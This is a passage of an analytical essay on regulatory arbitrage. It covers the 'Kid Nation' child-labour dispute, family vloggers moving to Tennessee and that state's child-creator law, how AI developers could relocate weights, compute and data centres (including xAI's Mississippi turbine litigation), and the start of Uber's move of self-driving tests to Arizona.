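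New Mexico often exempted Scout camps and similar groups from its child labour law so that their members could do what would otherwise count as work. A labour department spokesman said that neither CBS nor Good TV had applied for such an exemption, according to Vialatte's *'KID NATION' PRODUCERS WERE WARNED, DOCUMENTS SHOW*, a summary of New York Times reporting. If they had applied, the state would have known about the show before filming began.

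Under the 2007 act, a producer could again argue that children on a reality show are not employed. The act defines a performer as a person "employed to act or otherwise participate" in the performing arts. The word "participate" seems to cover reality contestants who play no role, but they must still be "employed" to count as performers.

### Why New Mexico?

TVWeek reported that the producers had used a loophole in the state's labour rules. In the Associated Press' *Producer Defends Reality Show 'Kid Nation,' Which Puts 40 Kids Alone*, Forman denied choosing New Mexico for that reason. He said the state had "the right location" and that lawyers later found no legal obstacle to filming there. Asked whether he could have made the show in a state such as California, he said he didn't think so, but that the issue was "less child labor laws than labor laws".

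Both accounts may be partly true. The ranch was a ready-made western town already used in films such as "Silverado", and a purpose-built set was safer for children than real ruins. But in his answer about California, Forman in effect admitted that the law narrowed his choice of locations, even if he chose the ranch itself for other reasons.

The casting is better evidence that labour law shaped the production. The children came from 15 states, and none came from California or New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Kid Nation’ puts Hollywood labor tension into sharp focus*. Forman confirmed that he had avoided children from those two states because "there were some issues there" with labour rules. He added that he wanted ordinary children and had expected to find professional child actors there. That second explanation is a weak reason to exclude two whole states, though it might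 explain avoiding Los Angeles and Manhattan. Because the cast included no Californians, California's rule on taking resident children to shoots in other states also did not apply.

### The state's response

New Mexico's film office knew that someone was making a "highly confidential" reality show on the ranch, but it required no permit. A labour inspector first arrived on Friday 13 April, almost two weeks into the shoot. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Kid Nation’ labor law dispute intensifies* gives two versions of what followed. The labour department said the inspector saw the producers' work area on Friday but could not watch the filming. It said the production turned him away from a "closed set" on Saturday, and that he left on Monday because CBS's lawyers had contacted the attorney general's office. CBS's general counsel, Jonathan Anschell, said the inspector reached the set on Friday, photographed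 the children, left because Forman was unavailable, and did not come back until Monday.

On 1 May, Andrea Buzzard, an assistant attorney general, wrote to the production's lawyers that she doubted the child labour laws were "limited to traditional 'employment' relationships". She noted that one provision treated a child's frequent presence at a work site as evidence of unlawful labour unless someone rebutted it. The old law's wording supports her reading, since it covered children "employed or permitted to labor". Anschell nevertheless said later that CBS had received no indication that it was breaking the law. The letter was a warning rather than an order to stop, and filming continued for nine more days.

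On 24 May the attorney general's office wrote again to say that it now considered the point moot because production was over. It asked the lawyers to consult it in advance next time.

The injuries came to public attention after the shoot. Janis Miles, from Georgia, complained to a sheriff there in June that hot grease had burned her 12-year-old daughter's face while the girl was cooking. She also wrote that four other children had needed medical attention after accidentally drinking bleach. Forman confirmed both incidents but called them accidents that could happen in any kitchen or camp, and said the children got immediate care. The Santa Fe County sheriff, who received the complaint from Georgia, found "no prosecutable evidence of neglect or abuse". A civil suit would have been difficult too, because the parents had waived their right to sue if their children died or were hurt. More than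 a decade later, Ajodha said that nobody had abused the children, but the show was more exploitative than he remembered.

In August, after the press coverage, Attorney General Gary King reopened the inquiry. His office planned to examine the missing permits, the contract with the parents and how the inspector had been treated. It dropped the matter about three months later because no one had made a formal complaint to the office and no state agency had asked it to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost chances in 'Kid Nation'*. The labour department, which had accused the production of shutting out its inspector, said it had no plans to investigate either. The state never tested in court whether the children were employees.

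The performers' unions had little more effect. The American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (AFTRA) announced its own inquiry in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Kid Nation’s’ current reality*, AFTRA's agreement covered the show's host and announcer but generally not amateur contestants, so the union first had to establish which category the children belonged to. It does not appear to have published a finding. CBS held the copyright through a non-union subsidiary, Magic Molehill Productions. A Writers Guild official said networks use such companies to distance themselves from liability for working conditions.

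A conviction would have cost CBS very little. Under the old law, the fine for a first conviction was between $25 and $300 per offence. At one offence per child, the fines could not have exceeded $12,000, while the promised payments of $5,000 per child came to $200,000. A conviction was also unlikely. The legislature's analysts asked all 14 of the state's district attorneys whether they had ever received a case under that law, and none said yes. The expected penalty, p × F in the earlier inequality for the decision to move, was therefore close to zero. Public criticism was not an obvious deterrent either, since the president of CBS Entertainment said in July that a reality show had to stir public debate to change television.

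An inspector could have protected the children only while they were on the ranch. By August, filming was over, and it was too late to shorten their working days or provide lessons. New Mexico's child labour law regulated how producers used children, not what a network could broadcast, so it did not cover the finished series, which CBS began showing on 19 September.

CBS was already casting a second season, and its application form required children and parents to have passports. That suggests the network was at least considering filming abroad, where New Mexico's new limits would not apply. It cancelled the show after one season because of low ratings.

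New Mexico's detailed rules for child performers took effect on 30 June 2008, a year after the act. The state now requires a certificate for each child performer before employment begins, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *About the Child Labor Section*. This lets officials check a production before work starts, but only if the producer accepts that the children are employed and applies for the certificates.

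## Family video makers and the move from California to Tennessee

The makers of "Kid Nation" argued that the children were just living their lives while a crew taped them. Parents who film their own children at home can make that argument more plausibly, because they have no set, no crew and usually no employment contract. These parents, known as family vloggers, earn money from advertisements on videos of their daily life and from companies that pay them to promote products. California's limits on film sets fit this work badly, since they depend on there being an employer and a working day with a start and an end.

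### What California requires

Two California laws on family videos took effect on 1 January 2025. The Fashion Law's *The Two California State Laws Behind the Alleged “Influencer Migration”* (2025) explains that one of them, Assembly Bill 1880, extends the Coogan Law to minors employed as content creators on platforms such as YouTube. The Coogan Law requires 15 percent of a child performer's pay to go into a trust account, so if a toy company pays a child $10,000 for a video, $1,500 goes into the trust. But the bill covers only children who are "employed", so a video maker could still use the "Kid Nation" defence and argue that the child is not an employee.

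Senate Bill 764, the Child Content Creator Rights Act, applies to parents who feature their children in at least 30 percent of their paid content. They must put a percentage of their gross earnings in trust for the children and record how many paid posts they made, how many minutes the child appeared in them and how much they deposited. Parents can't avoid these requirements by calling the child a participant, because the law applies based on how much of the content features the child.

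Accounts differ on which income counts toward the child's share. The Fashion Law describes the share as a percentage of gross earnings, which would seem to include sponsorship fees. User Mag's *No, family vloggers are not fleeing California over a child labor law*, by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, describes it as a percentage of advertising earnings on videos that feature the child. Lorenz argues that many family businesses get most of their revenue from long-term brand deals, which the law doesn't cover. If she is right, the law gave parents much less reason to leave California.

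Moving to Tennessee can free a family from California's rules only if those rules don't depend on where the viewers are, because a channel made in Nashville still has viewers in Los Angeles. Assembly Bill 1880 probably applies based on where the child lives, as the older trust rule does. Whether Senate Bill 764 depends on where a family lives or where it films matters little to a family that leaves for good, since both change. The difference would matter to a California family that drove to Nevada to film, or a Tennessee family that filmed a holiday at Disneyland.

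### The families who went to Tennessee

In early 2025, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit users began to claim that family vloggers were fleeing California to avoid paying their children, and called this the "Nashville Influencer Migration". The theory was based mainly on timing, since several well-known families had moved or announced moves around the time the laws took effect.

User Mag counts three high-profile families, all bound for Tennessee, and relays the reasons they gave, mostly from reporting by Fortesa Latifi in Rolling Stone:

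- The LaBrants, who have 12.8 million YouTube subscribers, had announced their move two years earlier, saying God was calling them there. Cole LaBrant's mother added that they wanted to be closer to family, that Tennessee suited their conservative values and that it has no state income tax. She said they had been putting money in a fund for their children for years.
- A representative of Cecily Bauchmann, a mother of four, said the law "did not influence" her move, which was about family ties and her husband's career.
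- Brittany Xavier said she wanted a stronger community, a slower pace of life and a good climate for growing food. She called the idea that her family had moved to avoid paying its children "so laughable".

The LaBrants have the most convincing case that they did not move because of the law, since they announced the move well before Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 764 in September 2024. They would have had to foresee the law when no state had one like it in force. The only evidence for Bauchmann and Xavier's account is their own word. They may well be telling the truth, but a parent who did move to keep a child's money would be unlikely to admit it to viewers who watch because of the children.

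Lorenz also points to people who moved to Tennessee with no such law to escape. The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, relocated from Los Angeles to Nashville in 2020 and took its presenters with it. The conservative commentators Robby Starbuck and Tomi Lahren made the same move. Carlos and Alexa PenaVega, who have three children, left Hawaii for Nashville, though Hawaii had no child-influencer law. These cases show that Tennessee was attracting conservative creators for other reasons, so it would not be surprising if a few Californian families were among them. They don't rule out that some of those families also cared about the trust accounts.

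Her evidence that the industry in California is growing is weaker. She cites figures from Influencity, a digital marketing platform, that put two-thirds of top creators in California and twice as many creators there as in second-place New York. Influencity also classed 5.45 percent of California's population as professional content creators in 2020. That would be about two million people, so its definition of "professional" must be loose. The 2020 figure also predates the law by more than four years. Lorenz says the number has grown since, but the industry as a whole can grow even while family video makers, a small part of it, leave.

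### The trust account against the cost of moving

The inequality from the first section gives a rough test of the theory. Two of its terms are close to zero. The family loses no sales by moving, because its audience is online, and it avoids no delay, because the law doesn't make anyone wait. The penalty term is also zero if the family has really left. That leaves the yearly cost of the trust account, plus any tax saved, to compare with the cost of moving a household.

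The trust account is an unusual compliance cost because the money stays in the family. Parents who would have saved as much for the child anyway lose nothing but some paperwork. Parents who would have spent it on a house lose nearly all of it, at least until the child turns 18. Their real cost is therefore

C = (1 − v) × s × G

where G is the yearly gross income that counts, s is the share that goes into the trust, and v is how much the parents value a dollar in the child's account compared with a dollar of their own.

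Tennessee's later law has a formula that can serve as a guide to the child's share. According to LegiList's *SB 1469* (2026), a single child's share of a video's earnings is at least half the percentage of the video in which the child features. A child who features in half of a video is owed at least a quarter of what it earns, and one who features in all of it is owed at least half. The share is calculated before the parents deduct any expenses, so it may be a larger part of the profit than of the gross.

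In an invented example, a family grosses $600,000 a year, $200,000 from advertisements and $400,000 from sponsors. Its one child appears in half of every video, so s is 25 percent. After expenses, the parents have $400,000 of taxable income, which California taxes at an assumed 8 percent. Selling the house, buying another and hiring movers would cost $100,000.

| What the family saves by leaving | Per year | Over five years |
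|---|---|---|
| Trust deposits, if the parents would have saved as much anyway | $0 | $0 |
| Trust deposits, if only advertising counts and v is one half | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| Trust deposits, if only advertising counts and v is zero | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Trust deposits, if all income counts and v is zero | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| State income tax | $32,000 | $160,000 |

On these figures, the tax saving alone would pay for the move within about three years. Avoiding the trust account requirement could also pay for it, if the parents valued each dollar in the child's account at 50 cents or less. The figures therefore don't refute the theory that families move to escape the child-influencer law, but the theory is hard to test because a family seeking lower taxes and one seeking to keep its child's share would make the same move.

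Parents who objected to the duty could also avoid it by showing their children less. A family that kept its children below 30 percent of its paid content could stay in California and owe nothing under Senate Bill 764. Some channels would lose their audience if they did this, because people watch them to see the children. For the rest, changing the videos would cost far less than moving.

### Tennessee passes its own law

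Tennessee soon passed its own law on minors in online content. Senator Page Walley filed Senate Bill 1469 in October 2025. The Senate passed it 29 to 2 on 19 March 2026 and the House passed it 92 to 0 on 2 April, according to FastDemocracy (2026), a legislative tracking service. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 16 April. The State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) lists it as Public Chapter 687, in force since 1 July.

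The core of the law resembles California's. According to LegiList's summary, it applies if a child features in at least 30 percent of a creator's paid video in any 30-day period in the past year, so one month of holiday videos can meet this threshold. Showing the child and talking about the child both count. The creator must also have earned at least $15,000 from videos in the past 12 months, and the videos must meet a test based on views or the amount paid per view. The parent must then pay the child's share into a trust and keep records until the child turns 21.

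Tennessee also lets minors aged 14 or over, and adults who appeared in a video as children, ask the creator to delete it and sue if the creator has not done so within 30 days. This goes beyond the trust and record-keeping duties that The Fashion Law describes in California.

Sources disagree on whether Tennessee bans children under 14 from paid videos. The bill as introduced would have barred them, with a $2,000 penalty for each violation. LegiList reports that a Senate amendment removed both the ban and the penalties. But the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) summarises the same amendment as prohibiting under-14s from sharing paid videos "filmed in this state". A news report from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga mentions fines for creators who feature under-14s, while NewsTalk 98.7 reported only that under-14s could not earn money from posting their own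 content.

LegiList is probably right that the amendment removed the general ban, because it lists the amendment's changes individually, whereas the state's summary largely repeats the original bill. The caption of the enacted version, reproduced in BillTrack50's *TN HB1723* (2026), also omits the ban and refers only to "regulations for content creation that involves certain minors". A narrower rule against young children posting their own paid videos may have survived. Minnesota, by contrast, clearly has a ban. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, children under 14 may not work in content creation there, and any who appear anyway are entitled to all the profits.

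Tennessee's law is stricter than California's on old videos, and perhaps on young children. Even without a ban, it imposes the duty that the families supposedly left California to avoid. It defines a minor as a resident of Tennessee, so it covers children who moved there from California. Parents can't avoid it by contract, because courts must ignore any waiver of the child's rights, even if the contract chooses another state's law. This makes it harder to avoid than California's rule on taking child performers to other states, which applies only if the parties made the contract in California.

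A family that reached Nashville in April 2025 would have gone about 15 months without having to pay into a trust account. If only advertising income counted, the invented family above could have saved at most $62,500 in that time, well below the $100,000 it spent on moving. If sponsors' fees counted too, it could have saved up to $187,500, more than the move cost. The tax saving, unlike the trust-account saving, would continue for as long as the family stayed.

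Both states' laws will probably be hard to enforce. In Tennessee, mainly the child can sue over a missing trust account, and a ten-year-old is unlikely to sue a parent. The parent faces more risk later, if the child asks to see the account as an adult. Charlene Oliver, a Democratic state senator, questioned how Tennessee would verify children's ages and the trust accounts, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. Her colleague London Lamar objected that the bill would keep young people from money they had earned and might need for school or their households.

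Neither those objections nor any wish to keep creators in the state had much effect on the vote. In a race to the bottom, Tennessee would have left its rules loose and advertised them. Its lawmakers may have had little to lose, because a family channel doesn't employ a film crew or rent soundstages, and the state has no personal income tax on what the parents earn. Georgia took a larger risk when it tightened its child-performer rules in 2018, because its film industry could leave.

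### Inferring a motive from timing

The law and the moves were real, and the financial motive was plausible, but supporters of the migration theory never established how many families would have moved anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that California has 1,000 family channels large enough to attract gossip, and that 1 percent of them move to Tennessee in an ordinary year. Three or four would then move every four months. If a new law took effect at the start of a four-month period, those moves would look like a response to it, even if it had changed nobody's plans.

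To tell whether the law drove families out of California, a researcher would have to compare departure rates. They could compare family vloggers with childless creators in the state, who face the same taxes, house prices and politics but don't have to set up trust accounts. If only the family vloggers began to leave faster in 2025, the law would be a likely cause. They could also compare families whose children feature heavily in their videos with families well below the 30 percent line. Nobody appears to have made either comparison.

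Evidence of why one person made a decision can be better than a count. The creator of "Kid Nation", for example, admitted that labour rules had influenced his casting. No vlogger is known to have said anything similar, and the LaBrants' early announcement suggests that such rules did not prompt their move.

Tennessee's law has since provided another test of why these parents moved. CSE Institute's *Tennessee’s New Law Highlights Child Exploitation in a New Form* (2026) lists only California, Illinois, Minnesota, Utah and Tennessee as having such laws in May 2026. Parents who had moved to Nashville to keep their children's share of the earnings would have had a reason to move again before July, with dozens of states to choose from, while those who had moved for relatives, politics or the income tax would have had no reason to leave.

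## What has to move when an AI developer moves

A family that makes videos takes its whole business along when it moves from California to Nashville, but an AI developer can move one part and leave the rest. Five parts matter for regulation. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Part | What moving it takes | Likely time | Rules it might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre and its power supply | land, permits, electricity and chips | a year or more | pollution, planning and energy rules |
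| Computing job | renting machines elsewhere and copying software and data to them | hours for a small job, months for one that needs many thousands of chips | rules on training within a territory |
| Weights | copying files | minutes or hours | rules on storing a model |
| Service to users | running the model elsewhere and redirecting users' requests | hours or days | rules on where servers are |
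| Staff | persuading people to relocate, or hiring new ones | months | employment law and rules on who may build a model |

If a country restricts training on its soil, a developer can run the job abroad while its engineers stay in the country and start and monitor it remotely. But because the engineers are still there, lawmakers could regulate the developer with a rule that covers anyone who directs a training run from their territory, wherever the machines are.

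### Copying the weights

The time it takes to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

t = 8 × N × b / r

N is the number of parameters, or individual weights, b is the number of bytes that store each one, and r is the connection speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

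A developer might also want to take larger files. To resume an unfinished training run, it needs a more precise copy of the weights, plus the running averages that the software uses to adjust them, which can bring the total to about 14 bytes per parameter. The training text is larger still. The last row below assumes 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at four bytes each.

| What the developer copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
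|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Saved state of an unfinished training run | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Training text | 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | 13 hours |

Real transfers are slower, because other traffic shares the connection and the software checks for errors. Even at a tenth of the speed, the weights would arrive the same day. They would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

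Copying a model also differs from moving it in that the original stays behind. A court could order a developer to delete a model at home while an identical one kept running abroad. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people may have copies too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that for this reason no single jurisdiction is likely to contain the spread of such models by restricting them.

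Running a copy of a model takes far less equipment than training it. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each, so two or three servers could answer requests from a modest number of users. A service with millions of users would need many more.

### The site that trains the model

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much harder it is to move a training site. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, and is used for the chatbot Grok. According to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, the site's permanent power plant will have 41 gas turbines generating 1.2 gigawatts. That is enough for about 600,000 chips if each needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking.

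The money is on the same scale. SpaceX's investment in gas turbines alone is nearly $3 billion across its AI data centres, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. Another data centre it plans nearby will cost $20 billion.

xAI builds quickly and advertises the fact. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the land for the power plant in July 2025 and had the first temporary turbines there within weeks. Yet the permit for the permanent turbines came only in March 2026, and opponents were still contesting it that November, 16 months after the purchase.

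xAI could in principle move the chips elsewhere by lorry. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips cost $18 billion, or $300 million a month over a working life of five years. The company would lose that $300 million for every month the chips stood idle while it built a new site and found another 1.2 gigawatts of power. In the inequality for the decision to move, both the cost of moving and the value of time would count heavily against leaving, so a company in this position effectively chooses its jurisdiction before it builds.

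### What a cloud customer can change in an afternoon

Most developers rent machines from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, rather than own a site like Colossus 2. The provider groups its data centres by area into cloud regions. A customer picks a region from a menu, or names it in a line of code, when creating a machine or a storage area. Customers usually compare regions on price, available chips, distance to their users and any local rules on data.

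Distance matters less for AI than for many other services. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a server 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice that delay, and it matters even less during training, when no user is waiting.

Suppose a company in Dublin runs a chatbot on 16 rented chips in Ireland. In one afternoon, it could copy the weights to Singapore, start the same software on 16 chips there, test it and redirect users' requests to the new machines. Its staff and customers would stay where they were. The company might have to break a promise to customers about where it keeps their data, and it might have to keep paying for the Irish machines until the rental contract ended.

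A large training run can't move so easily. It may need tens of thousands of chips in one place, linked by fast connections. Providers rarely have that many idle, so a customer normally has to reserve them well in advance. Even if a provider offers dozens of regions, only a few could host the run.

AI computing is also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. The researchers divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

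The concentration looks greater when measured by computing power instead of by number of regions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, according to Gomes, which left roughly a tenth for all other countries combined. Construction since then may have changed the shares, but these figures suggest that a developer has many places to run a finished model and few to train a very large one. If the United States and China both adopted strict rules on training, few other countries could host the largest training runs until someone built more data centres there.

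### Cloud providers as intermediaries

This concentration gives regulators an opportunity, because a small number of companies rent out the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use them as intermediaries, much as they require airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to report suspicious payments. The providers would have four roles:

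- As securers, they would protect weights and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would log who used how much computing.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers report about their work.
- As enforcers, they would refuse machines to customers who broke the rules.

A provider already has billing records and basic hardware data that can probably show whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it has used. These records cannot show which data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test. To verify those facts, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove them without revealing the rest of their code and data.

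Heim and colleagues' proposal would make it harder to escape a rule by changing cloud regions, because it focuses more on the company that owns the data centres than on the buildings. If an American provider owed these duties for all its regions, a customer that moved a job from Virginia to Singapore would still have the same provider and face the same rule. To escape the rule, the customer would have to find a provider from another country. Developers with their own data centres, such as xAI, would also have to count as providers, or they could avoid the duties by calling their computing internal.

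Heim and colleagues write that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. Gomes similarly expects restrictions on model access to push users towards offshore providers and unmonitored equipment. Neither work measures how much computing would move. The shortage of large clusters should limit relocation for the biggest training runs, though less so for inference.

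Governments have adopted little of the scheme. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the United States had begun building the record-keeping part under Executive Order 14110, which directed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule. Since then, no jurisdiction that hosts a large amount of AI computing appears to have given providers all four roles. Whether governments do so still matters for export controls, because a foreign developer that cannot buy a controlled chip may be able to rent one.

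### xAI's power plant across the state line

Gas turbines are among the hardest things for an AI developer to move, unlike files, which it can copy. xAI ran turbines without permits for its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the American civil rights organisation. Residents of Boxtown, a largely Black neighbourhood near that site, fought those turbines about a year before the suit. xAI put the turbines for its next Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, but it does not seem to have moved the old ones there.

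According to emails and letters attached to the complaint, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans on 25 July 2025, and the department replied four days later that the turbines would need no air permit. The documents show three turbines on the site by 1 August, 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January.

The department considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, as Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. It set no limit on their number. In May 2026, when there were 46, it said xAI did not have to report new ones, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. When asked whether there was a maximum, the department said it was "evaluating the situation", and the number later reached 69.

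#### Did the rules differ?

On paper, both states' rules had to meet the same minimum standard. Each state writes its own plan for applying the federal Clean Air Act, but Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, points out in a brief that the plan must be at least as strict as the federal template. Under the federal rules, a company must get a permit before it builds a major new source of pollution and must install the best available controls. In this area, a major source is one that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog.

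Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources" but has no exemption for temporary ones. The federal standard for gas turbines says a stationary turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability", so by that definition putting a turbine on a trailer does not make it mobile.

The more lenient treatment therefore came from how Mississippi's officials read the rules. According to an NAACP statement, local leaders in Memphis had read them similarly, arguing that the turbines at the first site were exempt as "nonroad engines". The federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected that reading in a revised rule in early 2026, writing that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

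So there is little evidence that xAI crossed the state line to get a weaker rule. It may have expected a quicker answer or less opposition in Mississippi, and may simply have wanted a suitable site close to the data centre. The classification is a clearer case of arbitrage. Calling a power plant a collection of mobile machines is much like CBS calling the children of "Kid Nation" participants. But unlike CBS, xAI had the regulator's agreement in writing before it started.

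#### The arguments in court

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. The plaintiffs want the court to order pollution controls, impose penalties and stop the turbines until the company has permits. They point to concrete pads, at least ten transformers and exhaust stacks as tall as a three-storey building as evidence that the plant is not mobile. They also say that only the smaller turbines have the catalytic equipment that removes most smog-forming pollution.

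xAI's lawyers answered that the turbines were mobile and exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that suits of this kind by private groups were unconstitutional. The company also said it had relied on the state's letter. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) supported the company's position, describing the turbines as short-term equipment to bridge the gap until the site had a grid connection. That is a reasonable account of why a company would want them. It does not explain why a bridge should need no permit while 27 or more turbines are running.

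The U.S. Department of Justice sided with xAI, asking in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* to join the case and have it dismissed. The department cited national security and the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also wrote to the court, urging it to protect "vital state and national interests", as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports.

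Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October 2026 and xAI's motion to dismiss on 30 October. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that this view did not bind the court. She wrote that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. The case will go ahead, and the court has not yet decided on penalties or an order to stop.

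The Mississippi regulator has not changed its approach. In Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026), a spokesperson says the order does not bind the agency, which is not a party to the case, and that the litigation is not final. In July the state had set dates for retiring the temporary turbines, some later than the original deadline.

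The permanent plant is the subject of a separate legal dispute. The state's permit board unanimously approved its 41 turbines in March 2026. A state official said modelling showed that their emissions would stay within federal and state standards, according to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. The NAACP and two local groups appealed. The board heard evidence on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. If that decision stands, xAI will have a lawful power plant on the site, and the lawsuit will mainly concern the temporary turbines.

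Mississippi has been lenient about some things, but it also accuses MZX Tech of starting construction on about 30 acres without the permits required to protect nearby water. The state says it will seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million.

#### What a penalty could cost

The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. There are 455 days from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling, so if the court counted the whole plant as one violation, the maximum would be about $57 million. That is around 2 percent of what SpaceX has spent on turbines, and a company in a hurry might accept it in order to start earlier. If the court treated each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum could pass $1 billion. Courts can set penalties far below the maximum. An order to switch the turbines off could do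 the company more harm than any of these penalties, because it would leave expensive chips without power.

The chance of a penalty is also much higher than it was for CBS. When New Mexico's officials dropped their inquiry into "Kid Nation", the matter ended. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue, so the NAACP could go to court even though the state had approved the turbines. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's analysis from before the October rulings, said a win for the NAACP on this point would confirm that a state agency's approval does not necessarily block private enforcement. A company gains less by moving to a state with a friendly regulator if the neighbours there can sue.

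### Where the harm falls

The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The complaint describes a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Other residents have brought a separate suit over lost sleep and lower property values. The company says it regularly adjusts its operations to reduce the noise.

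The pollution is more serious than the noise, if the plaintiffs' figures are right. Their estimate has risen with the number of turbines to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The area already exceeds the federal limit for ozone, which forms from these gases and can aggravate asthma. These are allegations about what the plant could emit, and the court has not yet ruled on how much it did emit or whether anyone fell ill.

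Harm on a film set happens where the work is done, as when a girl was burned on the "Kid Nation" ranch. The harm from turbines is nearly as local, but their fumes can drift across state lines. Mississippi officials decided whether the Southaven plant needed a permit, but people in Memphis breathe some of its pollution. Mississippi has less reason to be strict because it gets the investment while part of the smog ends up in Tennessee. Federal air law exists partly to deal with this problem.

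A model may harm people far from where it runs. Someone in Brazil could follow dangerous medical advice from a model that a company trained in Tennessee and runs on servers in Ireland. Officials in Tennessee could inspect the training site without meeting anyone the advice had hurt, and officials in Brazil would have no data centre to inspect. The victim may not even be a user, as when a criminal uses a model to write a convincing scam letter to a pensioner.

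Moving model weights is also harder to detect than running turbines or overworking a child on set. The NAACP's lawyers counted the turbines from aerial photographs and used a thermal camera to show which were running. A studio teacher can see when a child is tired. None of these observations would reveal that a developer had copied two terabytes of weights to another country overnight, or that its chatbot was now running there. To act, the victim's government usually has to start with something it can find at home, such as the company's customers, local office or cloud provider.

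## Uber's self-driving cars leave San Francisco for Arizona

In December 2016, California stopped the ride-hailing company Uber from using 16 self-driving cars because it refused to apply for a $150 permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit, and fifteen months later one of Uber's test cars there killed a pedestrian. A state can directly regulate the self-driving cars on its roads because a car can only hit someone where it is driving, whereas a chatbot can harm people far from its servers.

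### A dispute over one definition

On 14 December 2016 Uber began matching riders in San Francisco with Volvo XC90s that ran Uber's driving software. A person sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had offered a similar service in Pittsburgh since September. In its launch announcement, it acknowledged a debate over whether it needed a state testing permit and said it had decided that it didn't.

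California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected the same day. In a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016), the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, wrote that the service was illegal but would have been allowed if Uber had first obtained a permit. Twenty companies already had permits, covering 130 cars. In a letter two days later, Neri and Tigno's *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (2016), the attorney general's office threatened to seek a court order.

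California's rules covered cars with technology that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving group, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars could not yet do that, because a trained operator had to watch them at all times. He considered them legally no different from a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

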